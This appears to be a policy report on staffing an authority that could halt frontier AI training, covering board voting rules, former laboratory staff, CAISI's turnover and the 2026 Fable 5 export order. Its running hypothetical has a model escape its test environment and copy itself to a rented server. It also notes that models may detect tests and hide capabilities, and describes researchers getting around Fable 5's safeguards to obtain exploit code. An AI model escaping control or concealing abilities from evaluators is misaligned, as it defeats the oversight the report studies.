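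In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) accepted that self-regulation could provide part of AI regulation but never all of it. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he worried that a badly designed system would benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

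Thomas had already argued that compliance costs would do little to keep new companies out, because frontier models cost billions of dollars to build anyway. That is plausible, but established companies could gain in other ways, such as by deciding who counts as a member to suit themselves. Thomas later gave the government control of that decision for this reason.

The history of finance gives Steele some support. According to an August 2026 analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress left stock exchanges wide powers to govern themselves in 1934, then greatly expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 after experience exposed gaps.

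### Whether an industry minority could stop a halt

Suppose an AI body copied FINRA's 22 seats and voting rules, and all ten industry governors opposed a halt. According to FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote*, a valid meeting needs a majority of the board, including at least half of the public governors. A simple majority then usually decides. The result would depend on how the other 12 members behaved:

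| Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|
| All 22, with the other 12 united in favour | The halt passes, 12 to 10 |
| All 22, with one public governor against | The vote ties at 11 and the halt fails |
| All except two public governors | The vote ties at 10 and the halt fails |
| Only the 12 others, because the industry governors stay away | The meeting is valid and the halt can pass |
| Only 11 of the others, because one is ill | There is no valid meeting |

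Governors can take part remotely, so absences should be fairly rare. But a united industry would need to win over only one public governor. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. With a margin of three, the board could lose one independent vote and still order a halt.

Thomas's appointment rule may give the industry more power than its votes do. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. Thomas wanted independent members whom the industry would respect, but the rule would also let industry governors reject anyone who seemed likely to vote for a halt.

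This arithmetic applies only if the board must vote to stop a training run. If a laboratory needed the board's approval to continue, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, ten votes out of 22 could not keep the run going.

Delaying a halt could be easier than blocking it outright. When FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato Institute argued that an AI body would face a similar constitutional problem if it kept a company's model off the market. Cato would leave such orders to a federal agency, or have them take effect only after a prompt review by one. In the invented case, that review could use up the three days available while training continued, unless Congress had authorized a temporary stop.

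Thomas also expected the government to handle the most serious cases, such as suspending a model already in use. Industry governors would then have less influence in an emergency than in the months before it, when the board approved the rules. Suppose one of those rules was that a model fails if it escapes in more than 5 per cent of trials. The model in the invented case escaped in 2 per cent, so it would have passed before anybody proposed a halt.

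### Rivals on the same board

The industry's governors would not always vote together, because their companies compete. In April, Thomas proposed a board seat for every member company. By July he preferred elected seats, partly because they would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals.

Thomas also saw an advantage in rivalry, since companies want the regulator to examine their competitors closely. A rival's engineers might be best able to find a fault in a laboratory's safety case. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 suggests that a competitor's report can be correct even if it is self-interested.

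Giving the industry votes is more troubling, because it could make the board too harsh on a single company and too lenient on the whole field. Rivals can gain from a halt that covers only one laboratory, so their governors would have a reason to support it on weak evidence. A halt on the whole field would cost every laboratory money, so all the industry's governors would have a reason to oppose it even on strong evidence.

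Governors might also go easy on a rival, hoping it would return the favour. Some companies also have stakes in each other. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic. Thomas cited voting blocs based on such holdings as one reason for an independent majority.

Recusal does not fully resolve conflicts of interest. If only the halted laboratory's governor withdrew, its competitors would still vote, but if everyone with a stake in the result withdrew, the laboratories' seats would be empty.

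Companies that use AI but don't develop frontier models could fill some industry seats instead. A bank or hospital group has reason to weigh the risks of both continuing and halting, because an AI-assisted attack would harm it and a long halt would deprive it of useful tools. The White House plan would have given Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards, and Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve a seat for an industry that uses AI. A bank might own shares in a laboratory or depend on its models, but it would have less to gain from shutting one down than a rival laboratory would. The laboratories could still lend engineers to the technical committees and give evidence at hearings, but they would not vote on whether they or their rivals must stop.

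## Former laboratory staff and the shortage of qualified outsiders

Former laboratory staff could give a pause authority inside knowledge without giving any company a vote. Few other people have that knowledge, so an authority might struggle to do without former staff. But they often keep ties to their old employers, and in April 2026 one former researcher lost the top job at the US government's testing unit, reportedly because of such a tie.

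### What former staff know

People who have worked on training runs know what laboratories tend to leave out of a safety case. Suppose the laboratory in the invented case replies that it has fixed the fault behind the 4 escapes. A former engineer would ask whether the laboratory had changed the model or only the test environment, and would also ask for the same test on earlier saved versions of the model. If those versions escaped less often, further training is probably making the problem worse. A clever outsider might think of these questions eventually, but the authority has only three days.

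Former staff also know how companies decide to release a model, including who has to sign off and which tests get shortened when a launch date is close. They would know to ask for the failed attempts as well as the final report, because a board that saw only the pass from a series of attempts would be badly misled. An unsafe model with a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

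Some former staff left their laboratory because they thought it was taking too much risk. Giving up a laboratory salary is better evidence of independence than anything a candidate could say at a hearing. Working at a laboratory also doesn't turn everyone against a slowdown, as the employees' petition to Washington showed.

This knowledge goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left Anthropic two years ago would not have seen Claude write most of the company's code. A two-year cooling-off period would therefore remove much of what makes former staff useful, along with some of the conflict of interest. An authority with a legal right to enter laboratories could keep its members' knowledge up to date. After a few years there, members might know more about current practice than most former laboratory staff.

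### Ties that outlast the job

Shares are the easiest tie to measure. Suppose a former engineer still owns $3 million of shares in a laboratory, and a halt would cut their value by 10 per cent. Voting for the halt would cost the engineer $300,000, which could be more than a year's pay from the authority. The engineer might also gain from halting a rival, so withdrawing only from cases about the old employer would not be enough. Selling the shares would help, though that can be difficult before a company is listed on a stock exchange.

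Friendships are harder to deal with. A member who can call a former colleague may learn in ten minutes what a formal request would take a week to find out, but may also find it painful to stop a project that friends have worked on for a year. The authority could require members to record such calls, so that the other members could at least judge what the caller had heard.

Confidentiality agreements can also stop members from sharing what they know. A member might remember that the laboratory saw similar escapes a year ago and blamed the test software, but an old contract might forbid the member from telling the authority. Congress could override such contracts for information given to the authority. It would be harder to protect a company whose secrets were read by a member who later went back to work for its competitor.

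The pay gap gives members a reason to return to the laboratories. If the authority paid $200,000 a year, an engineer who could earn Thomas's $1 million at a laboratory would give up $2.4 million over a three-year term. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so a member who offended one would lose access to a large share of the jobs. Nguyen and colleagues also worried about this, and wanted evaluation to be a profession rather than "a waystation to frontier company employment".

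Former staff can also be too hostile. If an engineer who had resigned in anger cast the deciding vote for a halt, the company would say the engineer acted out of resentment, and many people would believe it even if good evidence supported the halt. But a candidate may think poorly of a laboratory's safety work without holding a grudge. An appointing body could check whether the candidate had judged the former employer and its rivals by the same standard.

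Most of these ties are to one company, but much of the knowledge applies to all of them, so an authority could appoint former staff from two or three laboratories. If a former OpenAI employee withdrew from a case about OpenAI, a colleague who had worked at Google DeepMind would still know how a training run works. The authority would keep some inside knowledge in every case, though members might still own shares in a rival or want to return to the industry.

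### The leadership of CAISI

The clearest recent example of how a government treats former laboratory staff comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. CAISI cannot order a halt, but its director needs much of the same expertise as a member of a body that could.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the unit, but he left within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign, and that his removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary that August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was ousted four days into the job and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

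The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected somebody else while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell had written in an earlier version of the story that Burns would leave CAISI, so it may have been unclear even then whether he had properly started.

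In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then dropped him. The accounts differ on whether he was already in the post, and there is no reason for the change in the department's version. The reported reason is plausible, because the government was in a serious dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

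People usually worry that a former employee will go easy on the company. If the Post's account is right, this case was different, because a government that is fighting the company may want a director who will be hard on it. A written rule on which past jobs disqualify a candidate, published before anyone applies, would make it easier to tell these two concerns apart. It would also spare candidates from leaving a well-paid job for a post they soon lose, which in this case lasted four days.

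The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had no obvious tie to a frontier laboratory. He had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit technology research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Before that he had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research.

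Fall held the post for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the department's statement in April had called him the "next Director" and did not mention a short stay. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced out both men, and asked the department to justify each departure. In October Fall became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

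Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became CAISI's acting director. He also runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose work also covers quantum technology, manufacturing and biotechnology. He had taken over NIST only on 30 June, according to NIST (2026). The department told Axios that it expected to name a new director within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the head of NIST was still filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

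The turnover did not stop all of CAISI's technical work. In July, it and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Staff can evidently keep testing models for a while without a settled leader, but a pause authority would be in a worse position because someone has to sign the order to halt development.

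Fall's departure also suggests that choosing a director without laboratory ties does not guarantee stability. The government first dropped a candidate with recent experience at two laboratories, then lost a director who had made his career elsewhere. Candidates now have to worry about job security as well as pay.

### How much expertise the public budget can buy

Nguyen and colleagues expected that a new oversight body's scarcest resource, inside and outside government, would be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. They thought this expertise had increasingly moved into private companies. Budgets give a rough idea of how hard it would be for a government to hire such experts back.

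CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The table compares these budgets with FINRA's and shows how many engineers each body could employ if it spent its whole budget on their pay. The first pay rate is Thomas's estimate, and the second is an assumed public salary.

| Body | Annual budget | Engineers at $1 million each | Engineers at $200,000 each |
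|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | 10 | 50 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 80 | 400 |
| FINRA | $1.3 billion | 1,300 | 6,500 |

These figures are upper limits on how many people each body could employ, because each also has to pay for offices and managers, and the two AI institutes need computing power to run their tests. Some engineers would accept much less than $1 million to do work they thought important, so the number CAISI could afford probably lies between the two columns.

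CAISI's budget would make it hard to do a pause authority's work. If five laboratories produced 40 hearings a year, as in the earlier estimate, and a team of five needed two months to prepare for each, the authority would need about 33 full-time examiners. They would cost about $33 million a year at Thomas's rate, or $6.7 million at $200,000 each. CAISI could afford the lower figure, but it would have only $3.3 million left for computers, offices and everything else it does.

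The unit also seems to have lost staff. In 2025 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that CAISI's predecessor had less capacity and NIST had fewer staff. ABC News reported further departures in 2026. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the unit more money and support.

Part of the shortage therefore results from a choice about how much to spend. Even $33 million is very little compared with the billions of dollars it costs to build a frontier model. A larger budget could persuade more engineers to leave the laboratories, but most of them would still have shares in their former employers, friends who work there and confidentiality agreements. More money would do much less to increase the number of people who understand frontier models and have never worked for the companies that build them.

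### How exclusion rules shrink the pool

An authority that barred everyone with a tie to an AI laboratory might have trouble filling its seats. The table shows how the rules would combine if 1,000 people in the United States could competently judge a safety case for a frontier model. All of its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| Rule | Assumed share of the remaining people excluded | People left |
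|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 1,000 |
| Nobody who works for a laboratory or left one in the past two years | 60% | 400 |
| Nobody who owns shares in a laboratory | 25% | 300 |
| Nobody whose research a laboratory funds | 30% | 210 |
| Nobody without a security clearance | 80% | 42 |

Each of these rules is easy to defend, but together they exclude about 96 per cent of the qualified people, leaving 42. If one in five of those would accept a seat, the authority would have about eight candidates. It could fill a board of seven, but it would have almost no choice over whether the members included a security specialist or a biologist.

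The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each rule excluded ten percentage points fewer people, 102 would remain, and if each excluded ten points more, only 12 would. The calculation may also underestimate how many people hold clearances. People who have avoided laboratory jobs are more likely to have worked in government, so more than a fifth of them might already be cleared. If two-fifths were, the final pool would double to 84.

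Still, the example helps show which rules are worth relaxing. Suppose that 100 of the 600 people excluded by the first rule have left their laboratories and the other 500 still work there. If the authority admitted the 100 and they had all sold their shares, about 14 would pass the remaining tests, enlarging the pool by a third. If 80 of them still owned shares, only about three would pass. Shortening the cooling-off period would therefore achieve little unless former staff could also sell their shares.

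Clearances have a larger effect. If half of the 168 people excluded by the last rule could obtain a clearance before starting work, the pool would grow from 42 to 126. The government could begin vetting likely candidates before any seat became vacant. It could also reduce the number of people who need a clearance. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared confidentially with the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group within the intelligence agencies would help improve the tests without writing them.

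That arrangement would suit examiners better than voting members. An examiner would not need to see classified intelligence to test whether a model escapes, but a member deciding whether to halt an entire laboratory might need to know what a foreign government could do with a stolen model. Nguyen and colleagues also warned that any body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a major target for spies, so some vetting would be sensible even for people who never saw a classified document.

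The shortage would affect the staff far more than the board. Eight willing candidates might be just enough to fill seven seats, but they could not also do the work of 33 examiners. The authority could reasonably apply looser rules to examiners, because they would not vote. A former Anthropic engineer who still owned Anthropic shares should not test an Anthropic model, and should probably not test a rival's either. But that engineer could help build a better test environment, as long as someone without the same financial interest checked the work.

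### Ways to find more people

The fastest way for the authority to get more expertise is to borrow staff. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the frontier companies lend technical staff to build shared testing tools. These secondments would give the authority current knowledge without requiring it to match a laboratory's pay. But seconded engineers return to their company afterwards, so their conflict of interest is as strong as a current employee's. It would be safer to have them build the tools than judge the results. Even then, an engineer could design a test that favoured the employer's model, so people from elsewhere would need to inspect the tools.

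Scholarships would produce people with fewer ties to the laboratories, but slowly. In a scholarship-for-service scheme, the government pays for a student's education in return for public work. Nguyen and colleagues pointed to the intelligence agencies, which use this model to cope with a similar pay gap. A student who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2027 would start work in 2029, and would need more time to learn how to examine a frontier model. The scheme could help staff an authority in the 2030s, but would be too slow for one that Congress set up next year.

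Those graduates would also be hard to keep. Someone who owed three years of service could be giving up as much as $2.4 million in laboratory pay, so a laboratory might repay the scholarship to hire them early. Banning such buyouts would prevent this, but it might also deter good applicants.

This is why Nguyen and colleagues also wanted stable careers for evaluators. An examiner who could become a senior examiner, and then run a testing division, would have less reason to treat the job as preparation for work at a laboratory. The UK has shown that a government can find leaders for this work among its own staff. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the interim director of the UK AI Security Institute came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and the new director had been chief AI officer there.

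A career path also requires an employer that people expect to last. Congressman Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, has called for a law that would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, and Transformer discussed legislation that would also raise CAISI's budget. Either change would probably reassure a junior engineer. Neither would by itself have protected Burns or Fall, because a permanent agency can still lose its director after four days.

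Another approach is to require less technical knowledge of the members. A board of generalists, such as former judges and senior regulators, could question expert staff and then decide whether to halt development. This would greatly widen the choice of members, since many capable people have never owned shares in a laboratory or needed a grant from one.

In the invented case, generalists could not read the logs themselves, but they could ask the two teams why one put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50. Perhaps the first team assumed the testers had accidentally left the model a way out, and the second assumed they had not. A generalist could then order the staff to check that point before the three days ran out.

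Members might see only one account. If the chief examiner settled the teams' disagreement first and sent the board a single estimate of 1 in 200, members would not know what to ask. The law could give each team the right to present its own findings to the members. At least one or two technical members would also help, because they could notice when a confident summary rested on a weak test. Former laboratory staff would be especially useful in those seats.

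People from other safety-critical fields could fill some of the rest. Engineers who have worked on nuclear reactors, aircraft or weapons know how organisations justify ignoring warnings, and some have refused permission to a powerful company. Many from defence and nuclear work already have security clearances. Adding 50 such people with no laboratory ties would more than double the imaginary pool of 42.

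Safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation would have to unlearn some assumptions. Unlike a reactor, an AI model may detect a test and hide what it can do, so an aviation engineer might trust 200 clean trials too much. Some months of training on old safety cases could correct this, and would take far less time than educating a new generation of AI researchers.

The authority could also use existing teams from organisations outside government instead of recruiting every examiner itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggested combining the security expertise of RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with that of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on civil and political rights. But they also wrote that no institution, public or private, had yet evaluated frontier models at scale. An authority that began work in 2027 would probably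 have to hire many former laboratory staff as examiners, then replace some of them as evaluators trained elsewhere became available.

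## The case for government officials

Independent experts and former laboratory staff can tell an authority how dangerous a model is, but neither group has a special right to decide what a country should do about it. Government officials have a better claim to make that decision because they answer to leaders whom voters can remove. They can also see secret evidence and force a company to obey.

### What officials can do

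Halting a company's AI development would affect many people who have never used its models. By June 2026 Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). If a company that large were stopped for months, people far outside the AI industry could lose jobs and savings, and stopping every laboratory could weaken the country against a rival. Governments already make such choices when they go to war or rescue a bank. People who dislike the result can vote against the party responsible, but they would have little power over a board of professors.

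Officials may also know things that outsiders do not. In the invented case, the danger depends partly on whether hospital networks could withstand an attack by the copy on the rented server. An intelligence agency might know of weaknesses in those networks that it cannot publish, or know that a foreign government is looking for the copy. Outside experts with security clearances could see some of this information, but the agencies would still decide how much to show them.

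If a copy of a model had already escaped, stopping the training run would not remove it. Police could get a warrant and seize the server holding the copy, security agencies could warn any hospitals at risk, and diplomats could ask for help if the server was abroad. An expert board would have to ask the government to do all of this.

Officials can also act quickly. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic about a day after the first warning, well within the three days in the hypothetical case.

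### An aviation regulator for AI

Two days before that order, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a government agency with the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Dario Amodei proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers:

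- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. The government would then use the results to decide whether to block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect it from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he did not say how. He worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of very capable AI.

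Like Hassabis's standards body, the agency would control only releases, so it could not stop the half-trained model in the invented case. Amodei expected that governments might need tougher powers, perhaps soon, if models came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He did not specify who would run the agency. The FAA has a single administrator, so a close copy would give one person the final decision.

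David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, dismissed the idea as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that any such agency would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same rules. More examiners would shorten the wait but not eliminate it, because a serious test takes time. His point about China is harder to answer without an agreement between the two countries.

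Ball (2025) gave officials a smaller role in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wanted the government to license several competing private overseers. Developers that chose to submit to one would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would supervise the overseers but would not order halts itself. Officials could influence how strict the system was by choosing which overseers to license, but that would not help them stop a training run within three days.

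### Who decided in June 2026

The export-control order against Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how officials would use a power to halt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, but *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that he was acting at President Trump's direction when he called Amodei on 12 June. When Amodei called back that night and said the order would in effect force Anthropic to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

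The warning that led to the order reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned the workaround his researchers had found. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

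Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The shutdown therefore hurt Amazon's own investment, which makes sabotage a less convincing explanation. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Officials said they had already spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which drew on Politico's reporting. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

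Officials could perhaps have raised their concerns earlier. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said it had also worked with the government to test the safeguards before launch.

### The evidence and the technical advice

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response went far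 beyond what the researchers had found.

The officials replied, reasonably, that they believed the model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than any other, so a small flaw in its safeguards worried them more than the same flaw would in a weaker model. An outsider who had found one way around the safeguards might soon find another that exposed more of that ability.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 was released. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

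It is unclear how much technical advice Trump and Lutnick had before they acted. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention, which could mean before or after the order. The role of government specialists in ending the shutdown is much clearer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes, and CAISI and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough. After more work, the heads of several agencies gave their approval.

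The final fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The last promise gave officials continuing influence over future models.

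Stopping first and investigating afterwards can be sensible when nobody knows how bad a danger is. The officials' worse mistake was to stop the models without publishing a test that Anthropic could pass to restore them. The company had to negotiate their return with at least five parts of the government, some of which disagreed with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A body of officials from several departments would need a clear rule about who makes the final decision.

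### Whether voters could judge the decision

Voters can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials did and why. The Commerce Department made that difficult by using an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. His order covered foreign nationals from every country, and he did not say which military uses worried him. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

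Members of Congress, including some from the president's own party, knew little more. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for basic facts about any halt, including who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when the public could use the models again.

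Officials had also cut off one source of independent information. In the week of the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government.

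Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank could help a criminal do the same. But CAISI could have published its conclusion about Fable 5 without describing the method. Even a short assessment would have let voters compare the specialists' view with Lutnick's decision. CAISI's assessment of another model, Kimi K3, did come out in July.

### The Super Intelligence Force

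In October, Trump created a group of senior officials to coordinate the government's work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously chaired the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*).

*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, listed three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described Ferguson as joint head and added the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks.

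Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It reports to him and his chief of staff. It must report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The group's work of coordinating policy and writing a report doesn't give it the power to halt a laboratory. It could recommend creating such a power, though Sacks would probably argue against a new agency. If its members sat on a pause authority, they could weigh a halt's effects on defence, finance and competition, but they would have to rely on specialists from CAISI or the NSA to judge whether the 4 escapes were genuine.

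### Favouritism and short terms of office

An official with the power to halt a laboratory could use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. Some people suspected that the June order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks rejected any link. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* described a wider suspicion that senior officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons.

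The government's treatment of OpenAI supports both sides. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, so officials did not restrain Anthropic alone. But Anthropic received an order backed by the threat of criminal penalties, not just a request. OpenAI's Sam Altman still complained about the government "picking the customers".

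Favouritism could do harm even if every halt was justified. A laboratory that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release may give way on other matters, such as the terms of a military contract. One person familiar with the June dispute told Axios that companies would now be reluctant to cross the White House.

Short terms of office create a different problem. Suppose that continuing to develop a model carries a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, spread evenly over ten years. An official who will leave in two years faces only a 1 in 250 chance of a disaster while in office, but would take the blame for all the harm a halt causes. If the official thinks the disaster would be 100 times as bad as the halt, the full risk justifies stopping, but an official who counts only the risk within their own term would let development continue.

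Lutnick and Trump acted without hesitation in June, perhaps because they thought hackers could use the model immediately. Officials are more likely to neglect a danger that builds slowly, such as a series of models that become a little harder to control each year. Experts with longer terms would have less reason to ignore it.

Defenders of officials can answer that unelected experts have no mandate to halt a training run if people would lose their jobs or wait longer for a medicine as a result. The experts may never meet the people affected. They can also have favourites, and voters cannot remove them for it.

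The argument is stronger for elected politicians than for the officials who handled the June order. Lutnick and Bessent were appointed, and the president can dismiss them. Trump cannot run for another term, so voters could punish only his party, and they would also be judging it on taxes and immigration. Congress is a more practical check because it can demand evidence or change the law between elections.

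### Letting experts recommend and officials decide

Many people would therefore have experts assess the danger and officials make the decision. Amodei's proposal works this way, as did the last two weeks of the Fable 5 dispute, when agency heads waited for CAISI and the NSA before approving the fix.

If the experts in the invented case simply told a minister to stop the training run, they would blur that division. The minister could not tell whether they thought disaster was likely, or thought it unlikely but were very cautious. The minister might also be afraid of being blamed for a disaster after overruling them, in which case the experts would in effect be making the decision. It would be better for them to report their estimates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, and explain why the estimates differ. The minister would then have to say how much danger is acceptable.

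Officials could still ignore the estimates or keep them secret, as the instruction to CAISI suggests. The experts would need a legal right to publish their conclusions, apart from classified details and instructions that could help an attacker. Congress could also make it harder to overrule them. One version would work like this, if Congress had already set a limit on acceptable danger:

| What the experts find | What the official wants | What the law would require |
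|---|---|---|
| The danger is above the limit | Halt | The halt begins, with a published test for ending it |
| The danger is above the limit | Continue | Training stops until the official publishes reasons for overruling the experts |
| The danger is below the limit | Halt | The official may order a halt of up to 14 days |
| The experts disagree, or have not finished | Either | The official decides and publishes any estimates, but a halt lasts only 14 days without a finding |

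These rules would let an official act on a sudden warning but make it hard to keep a company closed out of spite. They would also prevent an official from quietly ignoring a danger, because training would stop until the reasons were public. The 14 days are only an example, and a complicated model might need longer. Under these rules, Lutnick could have ordered Fable 5 offline on 12 June. To keep it offline after 26 June, he would have needed a new law or a finding from the experts that the danger was above the limit.

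## The case for ethicists and members of the public

If the law held officials to a limit on acceptable risk, someone would have to choose that limit. Elected politicians could do it, but many will have left office before a slowly growing danger becomes a disaster. Some people would therefore give ethicists or members of the public a share in the decision.

### Ethicists, representatives and citizens

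People who want "ethics and the public" on an oversight body can mean different kinds of member. An ethicist analyses the values at stake in a decision. A representative speaks for a group affected by the decision, such as nurses or patients. A citizen chosen at random speaks for nobody else, but a large enough group of them will roughly resemble the population.

Ethicists can help a board consider moral questions that the average number of deaths doesn't answer. Suppose the laboratory in the invented case says that its model would help find medicines that save 500 lives, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster killing 100,000 people amounts to only 100 deaths on average. The arithmetic is correct, but an ethicist would ask whether the people who might get the medicines are also the people at risk, and whether one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many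 years. Engineers working to a three-day deadline could easily forget to ask these questions, though the board might still accept the risk after considering them.

Ethicists have no special claim to represent anyone, though, and they disagree with each other. One who wants to save as many lives as possible might accept the laboratory's bargain, while one who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent might reject it, so whoever chose the ethicist could determine the answer. Defenders can reply that ethicists need no mandate to offer arguments, which other members can check and reject. This is a good reason to hear from ethicists, preferably two who disagree, but a weaker reason to give them votes.

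Representatives know things about a disaster or a halt that engineers and philosophers probably don't. A nurses' union could explain how long a ward can work safely without computers, and a patients' group could explain what another year's wait for a medicine would mean. The same damage can hurt some people far more than others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford but that might be catastrophic elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues thought the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

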